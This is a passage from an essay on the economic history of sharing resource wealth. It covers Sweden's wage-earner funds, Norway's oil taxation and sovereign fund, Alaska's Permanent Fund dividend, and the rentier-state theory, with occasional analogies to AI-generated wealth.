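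In September 1976 the Social Democrats lost office after 44 years. The funds, which the party's opponents had attacked during the campaign, may not have been the reason. Ikebe points out that the party's vote fell by only 0.8 percentage points, in line with a decline that began after 1968, and that the Centre Party had attracted attention by opposing nuclear power.

LO and the party then set up a joint group to agree on a version. The party's representatives wanted firms to be able to opt out when a fund's stake approached 50%, and LO refused. The compromise of February 1978 kept the share issues but applied them only to firms with more than 500 employees, and parliament would reconsider the rate every five years. It also added separate funds to increase investment, which firms would pay for in cash.

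The party's board rejected even this in June. Olof Palme, the party leader, told the board that the party had never decided employees should own a majority of the country's firms and that voters would oppose it.

Kjell-Olof Feldt, who became finance minister in 1982, led the work on a replacement plan in which firms paid cash and the funds bought shares. Only about 130 of Sweden's roughly 100,000 joint-stock companies were listed on the stock exchange, and 3% to 6% of their shares changed hands each year, so existing owners could keep control by not selling. Delegates at the 1981 party congress approved the plan anyway and sang the Internationale.

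The Swedish Employers' Confederation began its campaign against the funds in April 1978 and greatly expanded it after 1981. Between September 1981 and August 1982, public opposition to the funds rose from 38% to 57% and support fell from 27% to 15%, according to Westerberg. But voters ranked the funds only sixth among the issues, and the Social Democrats won the 1982 election. On 4 October 1983, the day parliament opened, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history.

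Parliament passed the law that December. It created five regional funds, financed by a 20% tax on profits above 500,000 kronor and a small rise in pension contributions. Each fund would receive about 400 million kronor a year until 1990. Union members held seven of the nine seats on each board, but no fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. Together the five could have held 40%, but they never combined their votes. When one fund wanted to put an outside candidate on the board of the clothing company H&M in 1990, the majority owner refused.

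### Abolition and where the money went

By the end of 1991 the funds held assets worth 20.1 billion kronor, including 2.6% of the value of the Stockholm stock exchange. A centre-right coalition under Carl Bildt took office that autumn, and its first bill abolished the funds.

The government moved the assets into a temporary fund and set out to sell everything by July 1994, shortly before the next election. It also divided the proceeds among many recipients so that a later Social Democratic government could not easily rebuild the funds. In 1992 it gave 6.5 billion kronor to two new venture capital companies, Atle and Bure, and gave shares in this venture capital system to the firms that had paid the profits tax. Research foundations and two universities received about 20 billion kronor, partly because share prices rose before the sale ended.

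Bure later invested in private hospitals and in private schools that the state paid for through vouchers. So money that a union-backed government had raised to spread ownership helped finance private companies in the welfare state. The Social Democrats returned to office in 1994 but did not revive the funds. They used the remaining 370 million kronor to start a public pension fund that specialised in smaller companies.

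### Why the unions won pensions but not ownership

Swedish employers paid heavily for pensions and health care but stayed in charge of their firms. The share levy would have taken that control away, though it would have cost them no more than a 20% profits tax. Their willingness to consider Waldenström's scheme suggests that they objected mainly to losing control. Other governments recognised the same concern. A Dutch government plan of 1975 would have given employees' funds shares without votes. France's compulsory profit-sharing, introduced in 1967, compensated firms through the tax system and gave the unions no power over them. A share levy is therefore easier to pass if the shares carry no votes, though it then does not change who runs the company.

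But the threat to control does not explain why employers marched against the weak version of the funds. Westerberg describes the historian Ilja Viktorov's view that the campaign helped the confederation unite members who disagreed about national wage bargaining. Westerberg thinks employers sincerely saw the funds as a threat to their existence. They also had some reason to distrust the 8% limit because of the commitment problem, since a later parliament could have raised it.

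Ikebe shows that Palme and his colleagues told LO around January 1978 that they did not accept a worker majority. The employers' campaign began about three months later, so it is hard to argue that the campaign defeated the original plan. Ikebe blames the defeat on party leaders who believed in a mixed economy and on a movement too centralised for its members to resist them. Her order of events is convincing, but employers may have influenced the party without campaigning. Feldt, for instance, feared that the funds would discourage private investment, which any government in a market economy needs.

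The plan also offered voters no money of their own. In 1959 parliament had passed a supplementary pension by a single vote, and its opponents soon accepted it because every worker could expect a payment. The wage-earner funds paid nothing directly to anyone, and no pensioner's payment fell when the government abolished them. In 1981 the president of the metalworkers' union demanded a direct financial benefit for each member. A Liberal Party text in the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, contrasted the funds with company profit-sharing schemes in which people could eventually sell their own share.

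Individual accounts might not have been enough, however. In 1972 the West German union confederation adopted a plan for companies to transfer 4% to 15% of their profits as shares, with certificates for individual workers. The largest union, IG Metall, opposed it because it expected the shares to come at the expense of wages. The leading Social Democrats saw no advantage in it, and the plan failed.

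Warner, in *What is it actually about?*, argues that owners fought the funds as a threat to their existence, while most voters, union members and Social Democratic leaders thought the funds had little to do with everyday life. The polls fit this account, but support had once been stronger. When LO consulted its members in the winter of 1975–76, some 18,000 responded, and most favoured the plan.

The party's changes then gave many of them less reason to care about the funds. About 95% of the hotel and restaurant union's members worked at firms with fewer than 20 employees, so neither Meidner's threshold nor the later threshold of 500 employees would have covered them. Ingvar Carlsson, a future prime minister, told the party board that he struggled to explain the funds when he visited workplaces. He also said the party would lose badly if it campaigned for something it did not believe in.

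The mobility of capital was a real difficulty, but the plan failed before anyone could test how serious it was. Meidner's team expected multinational companies to shift profits out of Sweden by adjusting the prices their branches charged one another. Where this happened, the team proposed estimating the Swedish profit from the worldwide figure. Sweden already had some controls on moving capital abroad, and the team wanted tighter ones.

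Owning a local branch might also have given the funds little control. An LO researcher, Lennart Nyström, warned that if the funds took over IBM's Swedish factory, the factory would still have to make products that worked with IBM's systems. A small country that took shares in the local branch of an American AI company would face the same problem, because the parent would still own the models.

### Defenders and critics

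Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025) presents Meidner's proposal as a usable plan that frightened elites dismantled. Meidner himself said that the later versions shared only a name with his plan. On this view, the funds that operated from 1984 are not evidence against his proposal, because they never had the power to change how companies behaved.

Critics oppose every version because of the original plan. Bildt's government described the funds as an attempt to socialise parts of Swedish business, whatever other purposes their supporters had given. Opponents objected that power would go to union officials rather than employees, and Meidner's rejection of individual shares made this objection harder to answer. He hoped to prevent this by teaching large numbers of union members about business. Twenty-five years after the march, the editor of the business magazine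 Entreprenör wrote that most of the marchers he met still spoke of it with delight.

The two sides also disagree about how well the funds invested. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that the funds generally met their financial targets but gave workers little influence over companies. The government's auditors found that the funds trailed the most comparable share index by 5%, and another agency put the gap at 1.5%.

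Westerberg attributes the shortfall partly to inexperienced boards, a ban on investing abroad and private investors who refused to work with the funds. Much of the disagreement over whether the funds met their targets comes from measuring at different dates. The funds were 7.7 billion kronor ahead of what they owed the pension system at the end of 1989, but 2.3 billion behind after share prices fell in 1990 and 1991.

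## Norway's oil tax and oil fund

Norway claimed the oil under its part of the North Sea in 1963, six years before anyone found a large field there. No Norwegian therefore had to give up existing wealth, whereas Swedish unions had sought a share of companies that already had owners. The Norwegian state then taxed and co-owned the fields, and since 1996 it has saved much of the income in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about 3.9 million kroner, or roughly $430,000, for each resident.

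### From the seabed claim to a state oil company

In October 1962 the American company Phillips Petroleum offered Norway $160,000 a month for permission to explore its seabed. Officials took this as a bid for exclusive rights and refused. The following May the government declared that the seabed and everything in it belonged to the state, and a law passed in June required anyone who wanted to drill to get a state licence. In 1965 Norway and Britain agreed to draw their boundary halfway between the two coasts. Britain might have argued that Norway's shelf ended at a deep trench close to the Norwegian shore, and the first large field, Ekofisk, lies beyond that trench.

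The state offered the first companies mild terms because nobody knew whether there was any oil. More than 30 wells found nothing worth producing before Phillips discovered the Ekofisk field at the end of 1969. By most accounts, Phillips had wanted to give up but drilled because it was still obliged to drill a well for the state and had already hired the rig.

In June 1971 a parliamentary committee set out ten principles for oil policy, including national control of all activity on the continental shelf, a state oil company, and the use of oil to build new industry at home. A year later Parliament voted unanimously to create the company, Statoil, and it set up a separate directorate to regulate Statoil and its competitors. From 1973 Statoil normally received at least a 50% stake in every new licence.

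Oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Parliament responded in 1975 with a special tax on oil profits, on top of ordinary company tax. A company cannot move its platform elsewhere once it has built it, which leaves it exposed to later tax increases. The economist Raymond Vernon had named this form of the commitment problem the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971.

By the 1980s many politicians thought Statoil had become too rich and powerful. In 1985 the state therefore split the company's stakes in oil fields and took over a large part of them directly. *The government's revenues*, a page on the government information site Norwegian Petroleum, reports that the state held stakes in 183 licences and 44 producing fields at the end of 2024. The state pays its portion of the costs and receives its portion of the income. Statoil, now called Equinor, sold shares to the public in 2001, and the state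 still owns 67% of the company.

### How a field's profit passes through the tax

Oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22% and a special tax of 71.8%. They deduct the first before calculating the second, so the combined rate is

22% + 71.8% × (100% − 22%) = 78%

Suppose a field sells oil worth 10 billion kroner in a year, costs 2 billion to run and needs no new investment.

| Step | Billion kroner |
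|---|---|
| Profit | 8.00 |
| Company tax (22% of 8.00) | 1.76 |
| Profit subject to special tax (8.00 − 1.76) | 6.24 |
| Special tax (71.8% of 6.24) | 4.48 |
| Left for the owners | 1.76 |

If the state owns 30% of the field, Equinor 40% and a foreign company 30%, the state receives 2.4 billion as an owner and 4.37 billion in tax from the other two. The state's shares in Equinor bring in another 0.47 billion if Equinor pays out all its after-tax profit. The state ends up with 7.24 billion of the 8 billion, or about 90%, and the foreign company with 0.53 billion.

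Companies often sell oil to their own subsidiaries, and a low price would shift profit out of Norway. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, a public council sets the oil prices that companies must use in their tax returns. The multinationals that worried Meidner's team in Sweden could have shifted profit in the same way, but a barrel of oil is much easier to price than a component made for one factory.

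### Why companies still invest

A company can subtract the full cost of an investment from the special tax base in the year it spends the money, and from the ordinary company tax base over six years. Together, these deductions reduce its tax by 780 million kroner on an investment of 1 billion. So the state pays 78% of the cost and takes 78% of the income. If the investment brings in 1.5 billion, the company has in effect spent 220 million and received 330 million, a return of 50%, the same as it would earn without the tax.

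New companies may have no profit to deduct their costs from. The next year, the state refunds 71.8% of their losses under the special tax. They carry forward their losses under the ordinary tax. Norwegian Petroleum's *Fundamental regulatory principles* justifies this on the principle that a project worth doing for society should also be worth doing for the company.

This is close to a pure tax on rent. The investor who bet $100 million on an AI start-up with a one in ten chance of success needed $1 billion if it succeeded. Under the Norwegian system she would risk $22 million and need $220 million after tax, so the tax would not deter her. But the government would have to pay 78% of the cost of the nine in ten bets that fail. The tax is less neutral for a company with a limited number of good engineers, which may prefer to send them to a country where it keeps more of what they find.

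Oil companies have kept some bargaining power. Norway's *Petroleum Taxation Act* has a rule that let them write off large gas-cooling plants over three years instead of six. When oil prices fell in 2020, companies and unions in the industry lobbied for help, and parliament let companies subtract 124% of new investments from the special tax base. With the special tax rate at 56%, the state covered about 91% of the cost of an investment while still taking 78% of the income, so a company could make money on a field that was a loss for the country. Parliament later cut the extra 24% deduction to 12.4%.

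Still, the basic rate has been 78% since 1992. Whenever parliament lowered the ordinary company tax, it raised the special tax to compensate. KPMG's *A Guide to Norwegian Petroleum Taxation (2011)* (2018) notes that neither the high prices before mid-2014 nor the steep fall afterwards led to any change in the system.

### The fund and the fiscal rule

Parliament created the fund in 1990, but it stayed empty until May 1996 because a recession had left the budget in deficit and the oil income went to fill the gap. The first deposit was about 2 billion kroner.

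The state puts all its net income from oil into the fund and takes money out only to cover the gap between its other income and its spending. In its budget for 2026, the government expected to pay in 521 billion kroner and take out 452 billion, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. It also expected the fund to earn 461 billion in interest and dividends, enough to cover the withdrawal.

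The fund invests only outside Norway because spending all the oil money at home would push up wages and prices and strengthen the krone, which would hurt other exporters. The rule also made the fund easier for business to accept because the fund, unlike Sweden's wage-earner funds, cannot buy shares in companies at home. It may hold no more than 10% of the votes in a foreign company. A much smaller state fund, worth about 410 billion kroner, invests in Norway and its Nordic neighbours.

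Under a guideline in place since 2001, the government should spend no more of the fund over time than its expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4%, then lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget. On a fund of 20,500 billion kroner, 3% is 615 billion. The government planned to use less in 2026, 579 billion, partly to leave room to spend more in a crisis. The ministry estimates that using 2.7% in normal years would average about 3% over time.

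The 579 billion exceeds the planned withdrawal of 452 billion because the ministry measures spending as if the economy and tax receipts were normal, and tax receipts were unusually high in 2026. By this measure, the fund pays for 26.8% of the state budget, excluding the cost of the state's own oil business.

No law enforces the 3% limit, and a majority in parliament could ignore it at any time. It depends on broad agreement between parties. All the main parties except the right-wing Progress Party supported the guideline in 2001, and governments of both left and right have kept to it in ordinary years.

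### Services instead of a dividend

Money from the fund goes into Norway's general budget. Unlike Alaskans, Norwegians receive no yearly cheque. DFØ (2026), the Norwegian government's financial management agency, reports that 34% of the budget goes to national insurance (including pensions and sick pay), 12% to local government, 11% to hospitals and 8% to defence.

Parties therefore negotiate the allocation every autumn. In November 2026 the governing Labour Party agreed with smaller parties to spend another 7.4 billion kroner of oil money in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The deal included 1 billion kroner for hospitals, a maximum childcare price of 1,000 kroner, monthly transport passes at 499 kroner and cheaper diesel. It will also cover three quarters of necessary dental costs for people over 75.

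These benefits are visible, but it is hard to tell which of them depend on oil. The fund has lasted without personal payments that would give people a reason to defend it, so a rule can survive without them. Such payments may matter more where voters have less trust in the government to spend the money well.

### Pressures since 2022

Wars have twice raised Norway's income. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European gas prices soared, and Poland's prime minister called on Norway to share its extra profits. *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Norway's government raised its forecast of the year's oil and gas revenue from the original 557 billion kroner to 721 billion because of the Iran war. The government proposed saving the extra 164 billion, which under the 3% guideline adds only about 5 billion a year to what it can spend.

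Norway has also given more of its money away. Arbeiderpartiet's *Arbeiderparti-regjeringens forslag til statsbudsjett* (2026), the Labour Party's summary of the 2027 budget, includes 85 billion kroner for Ukraine, the same amount as in 2026.

The larger worry is that the budget depends increasingly on the fund, which paid for 21.5% of it in 2024 and more than a quarter two years later. Unge Høyre, the Conservative Party's youth wing, argues in *Gjenopprett oljefondets funksjon* (2025) that politicians now treat the 3% spending guideline as a target, since they can call any spending below it responsible. It calculates that a 20% fall in the stock market would require a budget cut of 120 billion kroner if the government were using the full 3%. The cut would actually be closer to 85 billion, because the fund keeps only about 70% of its money in shares. The guideline also lets the government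 spread such a cut over several years.

Jens Stoltenberg, who introduced the guideline as prime minister in 2001, has returned to government as finance minister. In August 2026 he wrote that it had always been a rule for spending money, and that the aim was to maximise the people's welfare, not the state's wealth. *Må komme alle til gode* (Skurdal, 2026), an editorial in the left-wing newspaper Klassekampen, supports him against critics who say Norway has become too rich and Norwegians complacent.

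The first budget under the guideline, for 2002, used 26 billion kroner of oil money, or 5,800 kroner per person. The proposal for 2027 used 608 billion, or 108,000 per person (Skard, 2026, *Vi er feite, og slankekuren starter snart*). Every budget in between gave politicians extra money to hand out. The finance ministry now expects a shortfall of 8 billion kroner for 2028 to 2030, mainly because of an ageing population and support for Ukraine. The sum is small, but from then on a party that wants a new hospital may have to cut something else.

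In November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's process for selling shares on ethical grounds. Stoltenberg had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its stakes in large American technology companies because of their work for the Israeli government. These stakes are among the fund's largest, so Norwegians already own a small part of the AI boom through their oil money.

### Whether good institutions explain it

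The usual explanation for Norway's success is that it had good institutions before it had oil. The dates support this. All men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913. The main union confederation dates from 1899, and Labour led most governments between 1935 and 1965. Parliament introduced universal national insurance in 1967, two years before the Ekofisk discovery, and paid for it with taxes and contributions. Civil servants also had a model in Norway's hydropower policy. Early in the century, when foreign companies were buying up Norwegian waterfalls, parliament required private power plants to pass to the state without payment after no more than 80 years.

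In *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl compared Norway with Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia. She argues that the order of events was decisive, because Norway already had a capable, tax-funded state when the oil money arrived, while the others built much of their states with it. In a 2006 cross-country study, Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik similarly found that natural resources slowed growth mainly where institutions were weak.

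But Norway's institutions did not prevent early mistakes. In the 1970s the government borrowed heavily against oil it had not yet sold, and by 1978 the country's foreign debt was nearly half of its yearly income. The oil price collapsed in 1986, and a banking crisis followed. The parliament and civil service that made these mistakes later designed the fund, so experience probably mattered as well.

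Britain is harder for the theory to explain. Like Norway, it was an old democracy with strong unions and a professional civil service, and it found oil in the North Sea at about the same time. It taxed the oil heavily but put none of the revenue in a fund, and Thatcher's government privatised the state oil company's fields in the 1980s. One reason may be that Britain had about 14 times as many people as Norway, so its oil revenue per person was never large enough that spending it all would obviously overwhelm the economy.

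Luck and bargaining explain some of the rest. Skard calls Norwegians the luckiest people of all, and the boundary, the last well at Ekofisk and the price rise that followed it all favoured them. The companies that stood to lose from higher taxes were also mostly foreign. They could threaten to leave, but they had no votes and could not fill the streets with protesters as Swedish employers did.

Norway's older institutions seem to have mattered most in how the state used its oil money. A rentier state can neglect its taxpayers because it lives on rents, but Norway's fiscal guideline keeps the government dependent on them. Even in 2026, taxes from the rest of the economy were due to cover 72% of the budget outside oil. The voters who accepted the guideline were already used to paying taxes and choosing between parties.

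## Alaska's oil dividend

Every October, Alaska pays an equal sum to almost everyone who has lived in the state for at least a year, including children. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund built from oil income. The fund held $91.9 billion in mid-2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), or about $124,000 for each resident. No other equal cash payment from a windfall has lasted as long, and several proposals for sharing American AI wealth copy it. Unlike Norway, which spends its oil money mainly on public services, Alaska pays cash, partly because Jay Hammond, governor from 1974 to 1982, believed that people who received cheques would stop politicians from spending the fund.

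### How Alaska spent its first windfall

Oil companies announced a huge discovery at Prudhoe Bay in 1968. The state owned the land, and in 1969 it sold drilling rights there for $900 million. Its entire budget that year was $124 million, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Within a few years legislators had spent the money on building projects, student loans, payments to older residents and grants to towns. Cole's *The Permanent Fund at 50* quotes a state senator whose constituents were demanding action because the state had "piddled away" the money.

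A pipeline due to open in 1977 would bring in far more. Hammond wanted to put half of the state's income from leases, royalties and severance taxes (taxes on oil extraction) into an investment account. Legislators passed a bill that saved only 25% and left out severance taxes, which brought in about half of the oil money. The state would save about $12.50 of every $100 in oil money, instead of the $50 Hammond wanted.

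Hammond vetoed the bill because a later legislature could have spent the fund. He insisted on a constitutional amendment, which voters approved in November 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*. Voters thus made the commitment seven months before oil began to flow through the pipeline. The amendment did not provide for a dividend, because legislators would not have accepted one.

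### A payment meant to create defenders

In his posthumous memoir *Diapering the Devil* (2012), Hammond wrote that he wanted "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would resist any raid on the fund that reduced their payments. Without them, he expected well-connected groups to get the money. In one year, for example, a programme of cheap loans that went to 6% of the population cost Alaska more than the dividends did. The borrowers had good reason to lobby for the loans, while few others noticed the cost. By contrast, a $68 million raid on dividends paid to 680,000 people would take $100 from each of them.

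He had also learned that the payment had to be visible. Early in his term, he persuaded legislators to double the tax on natural gas by offering residents a $150 credit against their state income tax. Almost nobody remembered the credit afterwards, so he decided to make the next payment by cheque.

In *Bull feathers, Jay Hammond and the purpose of the Permanent Fund*, Cole points out that Hammond gave different reasons for the fund at different times. In a newspaper column before the 1976 vote, Hammond defended it as savings for a rainy day. But he had been promoting shares in public wealth since the 1960s, when he proposed them for the fishing district he managed.

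Few Alaskans asked for the dividend, and its supporters came only after Governor Hammond got it passed. Hammond recalls that his public meetings met with "either derision or a massive yawn", and most legislators strongly opposed the idea. He threatened to call them back into session and strip their favourite projects from the budget unless they let the bill come to a vote. They passed it in 1980.

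### Zobel v. Williams and the first payments

The 1980 law gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there since statehood would get $1,050, and a newcomer $50. Hammond hoped this would discourage people from moving to Alaska for the money. Ron and Penny Zobel, who had arrived in 1978, sued the state.

In June 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law by eight votes to one, holding that a state could not reward people for having lived there longer. The same logic, it reasoned, would let a state vary university fees or taxes by length of residence. The legislature replaced the scheme with an equal payment and included children. Later that year the state sent out the first cheques, for $1,000 each, using surplus oil revenue because the fund was still small. Hammond disliked the ruling but conceded that it probably protected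 the fund better, since many more people now had something to lose.

### How the formula works

The 1982 formula, which is still law, has three steps.

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five financial years and take 21% of the total. This is slightly more than one average year's income.
2. Set aside half of that amount for dividends.
3. Divide it by the number of eligible residents.

Suppose the fund earned $2 billion, $3 billion, $1 billion, $4 billion and $3 billion over five years, or $13 billion in total. The formula's first step gives $2.73 billion, and the second halves that to $1.365 billion. Split among 680,000 recipients, that is about $2,007 each. These figures are close to those of 2016, when the formula produced $1.362 billion. If the fund in this example earns nothing the next year, that zero replaces the first $2 billion, and the payment falls only to about $1,700.

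### What the constitution protects

The fund has two parts. The principal is the oil money deposited in the fund and anything legislators have added to it. Under the constitution, the state can only invest this money, so spending it would require another amendment and a public vote. The fund's income goes into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which funds the dividends and which legislators can spend by an ordinary majority. In *Jay Hammond's curse* (2016), Medred quotes the first chairman of the fund's corporation, who wrote that the use of the income was "completely up to the discretion of the Legislature".

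Even the principal can lose value through inflation. A 1982 law provides for annual transfers from the earnings reserve to offset it, but legislators can skip them. In the year to June 2026, the fund earned $8.19 billion and moved none of it into the principal, for the second year in a row, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026).

### From the 1999 vote to the 2018 rule

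Low oil prices left the state short of money in the late 1990s. Governor Tony Knowles and most legislators backed a plan to trim the dividend and spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, according to Reuters' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. They put it to a non-binding vote in September 1999, and about 83% of voters rejected it. Hammond campaigned against the plan and thought it lost mainly because it did not limit how much of the dividend money the government could take.

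When oil prices collapsed again after 2014, lawmakers faced a $3.5 billion deficit, according to KTOO's *Alaska, Inc*. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money set aside for dividends, reducing it from $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. Legislators could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority but never held a vote. Walker said the cut was needed to preserve future dividends, according to the Associated Press (2017).

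State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment, which sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", had allowed legislators to set up an automatic payment that no governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state constitution forbids reserving revenue in advance for a particular purpose, and the court held that the amendment exempted only the oil money going into the fund, not the income coming out. Legislators must therefore approve the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it.

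In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings to pay for government as well as dividends. It limited the yearly withdrawal to 5.25% of the fund's average value over five earlier years, falling to 5% from the 2022 financial year. The withdrawal in the 2026 financial year was $3.8 billion, which implies an average value of about $76 billion. The rule limits the total but does not set the share that goes to dividends. The 2025 dividend cost $685.3 million, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). That was 18% of the withdrawal. Splitting the withdrawal evenly between dividends and government would have paid each person about $2,770.

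| Year | Payment | Election year? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,114 | No |
| 2022 | $3,284, including $662 for energy costs | Yes |
| 2023 | $1,312 | No |
| 2024 | $1,702, including $298 for energy costs | Yes |
| 2025 | $1,000 | No |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs | Yes |

Legislators approved larger payments in each election year than in the years on either side. This suggests they still worry about recipients' votes, although wars also raised oil prices in 2022 and 2026. Sabbatini reports in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation. The 2026 payment was the same apart from the energy money.

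### Whether the dividend discourages work

Everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, so researchers cannot compare recipients with non-recipients in the same state. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, instead used a method called synthetic control. They built a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, that matched Alaska's employment rate, workforce and industries between 1977 and 1981, and used it to estimate what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend.

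Between 1982 and 2014, Alaska's employment rate was 0.1 percentage points higher than its estimated rate without the dividend, effectively no difference. Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison for other states and years with no new dividend to see how often such a gap arises by chance. About 94% of these tests produced a larger gap.

Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points from a base of 10.3%, mostly among married women. Some people may have cut their hours, while others who would not otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs. This result is less certain than the one for employment, because it shrinks when the same mix of comparison states has to match Alaska on both outcomes and nearly disappears when Washington is the only comparison.

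Jones and Marinescu suggest that two effects offset each other. Research on lottery winners implies that the extra income alone would have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spent much of the money locally, and studies of similar boosts to spending imply that this raised employment by about 1 point. In a 2017 survey, 55% of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on work, 21% said it had a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

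The study is good evidence against a collapse in work, but its margin of error runs from a 3.0-point fall in employment to a 3.3-point rise. A 3-point fall would mean that nearly one worker in twenty had stopped working. The dividend came to only about $3,900 a year for an average household, and the state did not have to raise taxes to pay for it. A payment large enough to live on could have quite different effects.

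### Poverty and inequality

An equal payment matters most to people with little money. A family of four receiving $1,000 each gains 10% on an income of $40,000 and 1% on an income of $400,000. Children receive their own payments, so the gain grows with family size. Fortune (2025) describes a mother of two whose family's three cheques would cover a $2,600 bill with some money left over.

The money probably matters most in Alaska's small villages, where Hammond said private-sector jobs were exceedingly scarce. He hoped the dividend would take some people off welfare, but legislators didn't count it as income for eligibility, so poor families can keep both. In the 2017 survey, 40% of Alaskans said dividends had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years, while 20% said they had made none.

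A payment of this size can reduce inequality only slightly. If average income were $50,000 a person and nothing else changed, an equal payment of $1,000 would lower a Gini coefficient of 0.42 to about 0.41. Repealing the state income tax shortly before the first cheques had the opposite effect, because it saved high earners the most money. Comparing inequality before and after 1982 would therefore not isolate the dividend's effect.

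### Whether recipients defended the fund

Hammond was largely right for 34 years. His successor, Bill Sheffield, came within one vote of abolishing the dividend, then decided that doing so would be political suicide. Later governors promised not to spend the fund's earnings on government without a public vote. Legislators could legally spend the half of the earnings that did not go to dividends, but they left it alone until 2018 because voters suspected that spending it would shrink their cheques.

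Hammond compared the Permanent Fund with Alaska's Constitutional Budget Reserve, which holds money from legal settlements with oil companies and pays no dividend. Legislators are supposed to repay whatever they take from the reserve, but when he was writing they had reduced it from several billion dollars to about two billion and repaid nothing. Higher oil prices later refilled it, and legislators drained it again after 2014. The comparison is useful but not entirely fair, because the reserve existed to cover deficits. The constitution also protected the Permanent Fund's principal regardless of the dividend, so recipients mainly protected its earnings.

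They did much less to protect the dividend itself. Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full amount under the 1982 formula. Kawasaki, Wielechowski and colleagues (2018), in *We must elect leaders to save the PFD and the Permanent Fund*, urged voters to finally form Hammond's "militant ring" and put the dividend in the constitution. Eight years later, the dividend is still not in the constitution, and the state has not followed the formula since 2015.

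One reason may be that the dividend now competes for money with services that recipients use. In 1999 voters could reject the government's plan and leave it to find the money elsewhere. Once the fund paid for schools and hospitals, a larger cheque meant less money for both. To pay for a larger dividend in 2019, Dunleavy vetoed $444 million of spending, including $130 million for the state university. Opponents started a campaign to remove him from office, and he reversed many of the cuts. The dividend that year was $1,606, about half of what he had promised.

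### Low taxes and their price

Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, when oil money was pouring in, and has no state sales tax. The dividend did not cause the repeal, which came two years before the first cheques, but voters have since resisted both new taxes and smaller dividends. Hammond regretted letting the repeal become law more than almost anything else he did as governor.

He called a dividend cut a "head tax" because it takes the same amount from rich and poor. It also takes nothing from people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere, who he estimated would pay about a fifth of a new tax. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, makes a similar case against paying for government by cutting dividends. He notes that the middle fifth of American households received about $1,300 in investment and property income in 2024, while the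 top fifth received about $10,200. But high earners are better off losing a dividend than paying a percentage of their income, and Hammond repeatedly found at public meetings that people preferred smaller dividends to a broad tax.

It is unclear how much the dividend has reduced public services. Jones and Marinescu found no significant change in Alaska's spending on health or welfare after 1982 and a possible fall in education spending, but the states they compared with Alaska were a poor match on these measures. The trade-off between the dividend and public services has become clearer since 2018. In 2025 the dividend cost about half as much as the state's education department. When war raised oil prices in 2026, the state expected a surplus of nearly $600 million and set aside $115 million of it for schools, according to Smith (2026), *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil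 revenue bonus*.

The fund now supplies about two thirds of the money that legislators can spend as they choose. Alaska is therefore close to being a rentier state, although voters can still remove its leaders. Hammond noticed that economic growth can leave the government poorer. Because the state doesn't tax wages, a new worker brings in almost no revenue, but her children still need schools and the whole family can claim dividends after a year.

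## Saudi Arabia and Chad: oil states that do not depend on taxpayers

Norwegians and Alaskans could vote out a government that kept the oil money. Saudi Arabia has never held a national election, and no president of Chad has ever been voted out. The Saudi royal family has still spent heavily on citizens by decree, and has been most generous when it felt threatened. Chad passed a detailed law on sharing its oil money before it received any, then began to dismantle the law about two years after its first oil exports.

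Saudi Arabia and Chad are relevant to the fear that income from AI could free governments from needing their people, because the reasoning behind that fear comes from the study of oil states.

### A state with its own income

In a 1970 essay on Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy defined a rentier state by the money it receives from foreigners, such as oil companies. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he mentioned only briefly that such a government can grow without taxing anyone, which makes it more independent of its citizens and better able to bribe or coerce opponents. Later writers shortened this to "no representation without taxation", reversing the American revolutionaries' slogan.

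Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, applied the idea to the Arab oil exporters. Oil provided more than 90% of their budget revenue but employed only 2% to 3% of their workers, and the money went first to the government. Beblawi stressed that the rent has to come from abroad, because a landlord can collect rent at home only if somebody there is producing something. An oil state can live off foreign customers while the rest of its economy produces very little.

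The political scientist Giacomo Luciani distinguished "production states", which tax their own economies, from "allocation states", which hand out income from elsewhere. An allocation state gains no revenue when its people earn more, as Hammond noticed in Alaska. Luciani concluded that such a state can do without an economic policy, since "all it needs is an expenditure policy". Gray quotes this line in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*.

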